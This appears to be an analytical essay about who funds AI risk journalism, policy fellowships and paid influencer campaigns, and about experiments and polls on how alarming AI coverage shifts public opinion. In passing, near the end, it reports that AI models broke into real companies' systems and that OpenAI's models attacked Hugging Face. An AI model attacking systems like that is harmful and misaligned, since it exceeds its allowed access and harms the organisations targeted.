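The third charge is that a few donors have paid for the alarm. Freethink names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. It complains that reporters rarely mention these donors, and says any story about out-of-control AI should explain who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds their work.

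The money also reaches reporters directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, trains journalists for about three months and then pays for them to spend nine months in a newsroom. Time, Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and The Verge have all taken its fellows. The 2026 fellowship offered $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for people with more experience, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in grants from 11 funders by late 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of this, Tallinn 8% and the Future of Life Institute about 1%.

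The arrangement caused a dispute in late 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had reported that OpenAI was threatening legal action against non-profits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund the reporter's fellowship. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was attacking the reporting instead of answering its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions.

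NBC should have told readers about the link from the start, even though the institute's contribution was small. But the link doesn't make the story false, and Tani describes OpenAI as frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself.

The Washington Examiner tried to show in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that Tarbell's money affects what fellows write. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows, whose number had grown to 16 from seven the year before, and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Its examples are mostly about chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which worry many people who have never thought about superintelligence. The article doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so it can't show that the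 money made the difference. It does make a good point about staffing, noting that NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary somebody else paid.

Donors can influence the news without contacting editors, by deciding which subjects have a reporter. A newspaper with a free AI reporter will publish more about AI, and perhaps less about something nobody subsidises. Tani credits the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had a Tarbell fellow for several weeks and ended the agreement without publishing the fellow's work.

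In October 2026, Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, which was to receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Kevin Roose, one of the podcast's two hosts, had profiled Yudkowsky for The New York Times a year earlier. The grant came too late to influence that profile, but listeners should know about it when he next interviews someone from the AI safety community.

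AI companies pay newsrooms too. In 2024 the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, started a $10 million AI programme for big-city newspapers with backing from OpenAI and Microsoft. An OpenAI executive told Deck (2024) that the company thought AI could help local news thrive. In September 2026 OpenAI added $10 million by itself, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The Lenfest programme helps newspapers use AI, whereas Tarbell pays reporters to investigate it. But a newspaper that depends on OpenAI's money and software also has a conflict of interest when it covers OpenAI.

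The Pulitzer Center, which also funds journalism, distrusts both the companies and the talk of extinction. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced grants of up to $25,000 each for nine journalists investigating AI's present effects. It accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives". Because the Pulitzer Center also has a point of view, its fellows' work deserves the same disclosure as Tarbell's.

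### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico investigated the influence of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, on American policy. Bordelon (2023) found in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the organization was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He warned that the network was pushing an "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies tied to the network. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the findings in Fortune and described the influence as covert.

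A dozen or so fellows among thousands of government staff do not amount to a takeover of Washington, but a few specialists can have a lot of influence when hardly anyone else in their office understands the subject.

The non-profit that ran the fellowship, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, said it did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. An Open Philanthropy spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing or placing fellows. But in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for "the AI industry" to insert staff who might write laws about AI. He was right about the conflict, but the fellows' salaries came from a foundation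 that wanted more regulation than most of the industry did.

### Paying for public opinion

Both sides also pay people to persuade the public. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, began preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in October 2025 to promote federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

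Lorenz (2026) revealed in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, a WIRED article, that the group also paid social media influencers in the spring of 2026. One of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that America needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor. According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, an agency offered other influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. The article says the agency wanted people with "left-of-center" audiences and supplied sample scripts about China taking American jobs.

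So the side that calls its opponents alarmists was itself paying to spread alarm. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) attacked the campaign as deceptive. Its headline named OpenAI and Palantir as funders, while Lorenz more cautiously described support from people affiliated with such companies.

Build American AI also claimed grassroots support, citing a mailing list it had built mostly through paid advertisements, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about this. Transformer is a Tarbell project, but the same article criticised Public First Action, a non-profit on the other side, for presenting itself as fighting "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

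AI safety groups also pay for videos. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got only about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme on YouTube, which got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Freethink notes that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, so it could afford far more.

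People paid to make these videos do not always agree with their sponsors. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, and he had also interviewed critics of AI companies' hype without a sponsor. Some of the videos do not mention extinction, and instead explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving in unexpected ways.

### Disclosure

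Outlets disclose these conflicts inconsistently. NBC disclosed its fellow's link to the Future of Life Institute only after OpenAI complained. The Washington Post mentioned its content partnership with OpenAI in brackets in its article about influencers working with safety groups. Transformer names its main funder. The online magazine The Argument received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025 for journalism on economic growth and related policies, and later published a favourable review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Washington Examiner pointed to the grant when it noted the review.

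Freethink's proposal to ask who pays for a warning would be a good rule if reporters also applied it to reassurance. A story that quotes someone from a safety group should mention the donor, and a story that quotes Sacks or Andreessen on "doomers" should mention the super PACs. Paid videos should name the sponsor as well as carry the word "advertisement". Strahle's followers were not given the name, so they could tell that somebody had paid for her opinion of AI but not that the money came from a group campaigning against state AI laws.

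## What the coverage does to its audience

Frightening coverage of AI seems to change people's opinions only slightly, at least when researchers show it to them once. In experiments, calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" barely changed how people felt about them, and pictures of film villains had no clear effect by themselves. Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not reliably reduce their concern about present harms. Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2022, but nobody seems to have shown how much of that is due to the news.

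### The name "killer robots"

When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, critics accused it of using its name to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested this soon afterwards and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. She had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read a question about weapons in dry military language, and half read one about "lethal robots". In a second question, half saw the campaign's real name and half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

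The answers were almost the same. Most people opposed the weapons whatever the question called them, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. With 500 people in each half, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would have detected a large one. One reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that a comic-book name would make people take the weapons less seriously, and Carpenter found no sign of that either. Her conversations with campaigners suggested that the name was mainly meant to attract media interest, and it did attract it.

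In a study they summarised for Good Authority, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then asked 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards, so that only the first half had science fiction on their minds when they gave it. The order made no significant difference to opinions overall, and neither did the phrase "killer robots".

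People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed when they were asked about films first. The link with viewing habits is weak evidence that films change minds, because people chose what to watch and science fiction fans may differ from others in many ways. The effect of question order is better evidence because the order was random, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample. Respondents also only ticked titles on a list, which is a much milder experience than watching *The Terminator*. When people explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

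Arguments about the weapons seem to matter more than the label. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz agreed with Carpenter that the public opposed the weapons in principle. But his research found that support rose when he presented them as more necessary. So opposition to autonomous weapons may be widespread but not firm, and a government that said it needed them might win some people over.

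### Frightening articles and film villains

Two experiments at the University of Delaware tested hopeful and fearful ways of writing about AI in general. Scholars call the fearful one the "Pandora's box" frame, in which a technology escapes control and leads to disaster.

For her master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions into four versions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seemed depressed. The third included both, and the fourth had only a neutral introduction. She randomly assigned each of 176 students one version, then asked about their feelings and opinions.

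The fearful version of the article did not make the students more afraid, more worried or less favourable to AI. The only significant result was that the version with both benefits and dangers produced the most hope and enthusiasm. Obozintsev suggested that people trust good news more when an article also mentions the risks. That may be true, but the result could also be due to chance. She tested three possible effects on each of 12 outcomes, and with 36 tests at the usual threshold, one or two would be expected to come out significant by luck.

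The experiment was also a poor test of the killer-robot narrative, since the alarming version was about privacy and contained no robots. Obozintsev did not check whether the students had read the article. When an open question asked what AI brought to mind, many students described machines taking over, whichever version they were given, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". If students already think of Skynet when they hear of AI, one more worrying article may have little further effect on them.

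Her supervisor, Paul Brewer, then took part in a larger study with a national sample. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read a sentence suggesting that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither. The researchers combined each of these four texts with one of four image conditions:

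- no image
- an Amazon Echo and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two friendly-looking household robots
- the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

People then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where higher numbers mean more support for AI.

Support averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the fearful one. This difference was statistically significant but small (Cohen's d = 0.17). A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the fearful one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences had no effect. People who read no sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either group, so the study does not show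 that reading the fearful sentence lowers support for AI compared with reading nothing.

The images had no significant effect by themselves, but they seemed to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the Echo with the hopeful sentence. Comparing the two most extreme of 16 groups tends to exaggerate a difference, and each group had only about 120 people. The result is still plausible, because text and picture agree most closely in these two pairings.

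This finding also matters to newsrooms, because Terminator pictures rarely appear above positive articles. On this evidence, editors who put one above a warning may make the warning slightly stronger, while the same picture above a neutral report might have no effect. The researchers point out that they showed people one sentence and a couple of pictures, once, and measured opinion immediately. News readers see such material for years. The cumulative effect could be much larger than 0.17, or readers could get used to the material.

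### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026) made this complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. She wrote that such talk was "a highly convenient way to not address" harms already known. She found the timing suspicious, because Americans of all political views were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She didn't think it mattered whether the executives believed what they said.

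In 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature was already urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many in the AI ethics community say much the same. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and responds to the editorial.

"Distraction" can refer to an effect on readers, editors or legislators. A reader who has just heard about extinction might worry less about biased hiring software. An editor might drop a story about the software to make room for one about extinction, even if readers would have cared about both. A legislature might spend its hearings on superintelligence and never regulate hiring, whatever voters and editors thought. Evidence about readers doesn't settle what happens in newsrooms or legislatures.

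### A test with 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether readers' worries change. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran them between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited through Prolific, a site that finds research participants.

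Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about extinction, another only about present harms such as bias, and the third only about benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like The New York Times. They also registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

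The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. A plus sign means that people rated the risk higher after reading them.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
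| Impact of present harms if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. They don't seem to have distracted people from present harms, since most measures of concern about those harms rose. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, so the headlines probably had little or no effect on that concern. People in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

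Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction claim. It would have been clearly significant if Hoes and Gilardi had tested nothing else, but it just missed the usual threshold after correction for multiple tests. When they repeated the question in Study 3 with 4,800 people, the fall disappeared. The published figures imply that Study 3 would probably have detected a true fall of about 0.4 points but could easily have missed one half that size. However, participants in Study 2, half of whom were British, each rated one randomly chosen harm, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

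Another problem with the impact question is that people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, although the end of humanity would presumably be worse than misinformation. Either the scale didn't go high enough to show the difference, or people were partly rating likelihood. Given both problems, neither the −0.42 nor the +0.11 deserves much weight.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the claim, that hearing about extinction immediately makes people care less about everything else. They are less informative about a month like September 2026, when people heard about extinction every day. They also let people rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The main comparison didn't test what happens when an article about extinction replaces another article, as it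 does in a newspaper.

Hoes made a more cautious claim than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts the paper's evidence about individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

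In the largest count of AI harms in the news, which ended in October 2024, existential risk appeared in about 7% of the articles that reported harm, too few to have displaced much other coverage. Researchers could check whether this changed in September 2026 by counting articles about bias, surveillance and data centres, and bills and hearings on the same subjects, in the weeks before and after Jacob Coxon resigned. Lennard's own examples suggest that present harms were getting plenty of political attention when the warnings began, but they can't show whether that attention then declined.

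Some people who want more public pressure on AI companies object to talk of extinction for a different reason, which is that they think it doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from campaigning and policy organisations, argued that it had not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Messages about more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, did better in their tests. Ten months later, a warning about everyone dying got 169 million views, which shows that such a message can attract attention, but not whether it mobilised people for long.

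### What repeated polls show

The table gives two series of American polls, each of which repeats the same question to track opinion over time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how many people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

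| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% in late autumn |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Pew's series jumps by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then stays flat for three years. The share of people who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but that can't explain a jump two years later.

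Fear of extinction from AI has both fallen and risen since 2023. It was high in April 2023, when YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 people soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and slightly lower that November (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen ten points from its April 2023 level, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) found it rising again between March and June.

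The latest figures show a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Since then, the figure for liberals has risen by 19 points, while the figure for conservatives has hardly changed.

YouGov's panel is opt-in, meaning its members signed up to answer surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes all opt-in polls and compares only five that recruited people at random. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Changes over time in YouGov's results are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, since any bias in the panel probably stays fairly constant.

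### How wording changes the answer

Two of Roser's polls show how much results depend on the answers offered. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 34% said more good. In June, only 9% told Pew they were more excited than concerned. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much between the two polls. Pew also let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The negative answers were much closer, at 55% for Quinnipiac and 52% for Pew. Optimism about AI seems to be mild enough that many people choose a middle option when they have one, while most pessimists still choose the negative answer.

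The same caution applies to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure from another survey. "Could potentially" sets a lower bar than YouGov's question, which asks about AI actually causing the end of humanity, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. Concern about AI also does not mean that it is people's greatest fear. In April 2023, YouGov found that nearly half of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, but that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

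On another question in the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves. The poll came less than a month after Coxon's warning, in a year when AI models had broken into real companies' systems. The public worries about AI, but most people do not seem to think the main danger is machines turning on humans, as in the killer-robot narrative.

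Americans were also uneasy and wanted restraint in other polls from that autumn. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. In an October Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

### What might explain the rise in concern

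None of these polls ties the rise to news coverage. The big jump in Pew's series came around the launch of ChatGPT, when articles about AI multiplied and millions of people began using AI themselves, so a poll can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments show that coverage can shift opinion a little for a few minutes. Nobody knows whether these effects add up or wear off, so they can't simply be multiplied by the number of articles a person reads.

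Coverage alone does not explain the later figures or the political split well. Fear of extinction fell between April 2023 and late 2024, even though extinction had become a regular subject of AI news. At least up to October 2024, right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles on AI harms than left-wing outlets did, yet liberals were the ones who became more afraid. Partisanship may matter more than coverage. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in late September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Republicans may have been following President Trump, who had just called the warnings a hoax, though the split between liberals and conservatives could have other causes.

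Personal use doesn't seem to reassure people. The share of Americans using AI grew as opinion soured, and Gallup (2026) notes that the youngest adults have become more negative despite taking up the technology. They may dislike what they have seen of it, or they may dislike it for other reasons and use it because their schools and employers expect them to. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all respondents. These people probably use AI more and read more about it, so their answers don't show which made them afraid.

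Fear for jobs is a more likely explanation for the general gloom. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But job fears and extinction fears do not always rise together. YouGov found that between March and June 2025, the share of people worried about the end of the human race rose, while the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

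Real incidents are the other obvious explanation, and polls taken before and after several of them offer a useful comparison. Quinnipiac asked its question about harm in day-to-day life in March 2026 and again in September. In between, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for help in slowing down, and Coxon's warning dominated the news for a week. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%, a change well within sampling error.

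So the most alarming six months of AI news so far made no visible difference to that answer. The coverage may still have made people more afraid of extinction, since someone can think that AI will be harmless at work and disastrous in the end. Researchers could test this by finding a poll that was already under way on 8 September and comparing people who answered just before Coxon's warning with those who answered just after it.
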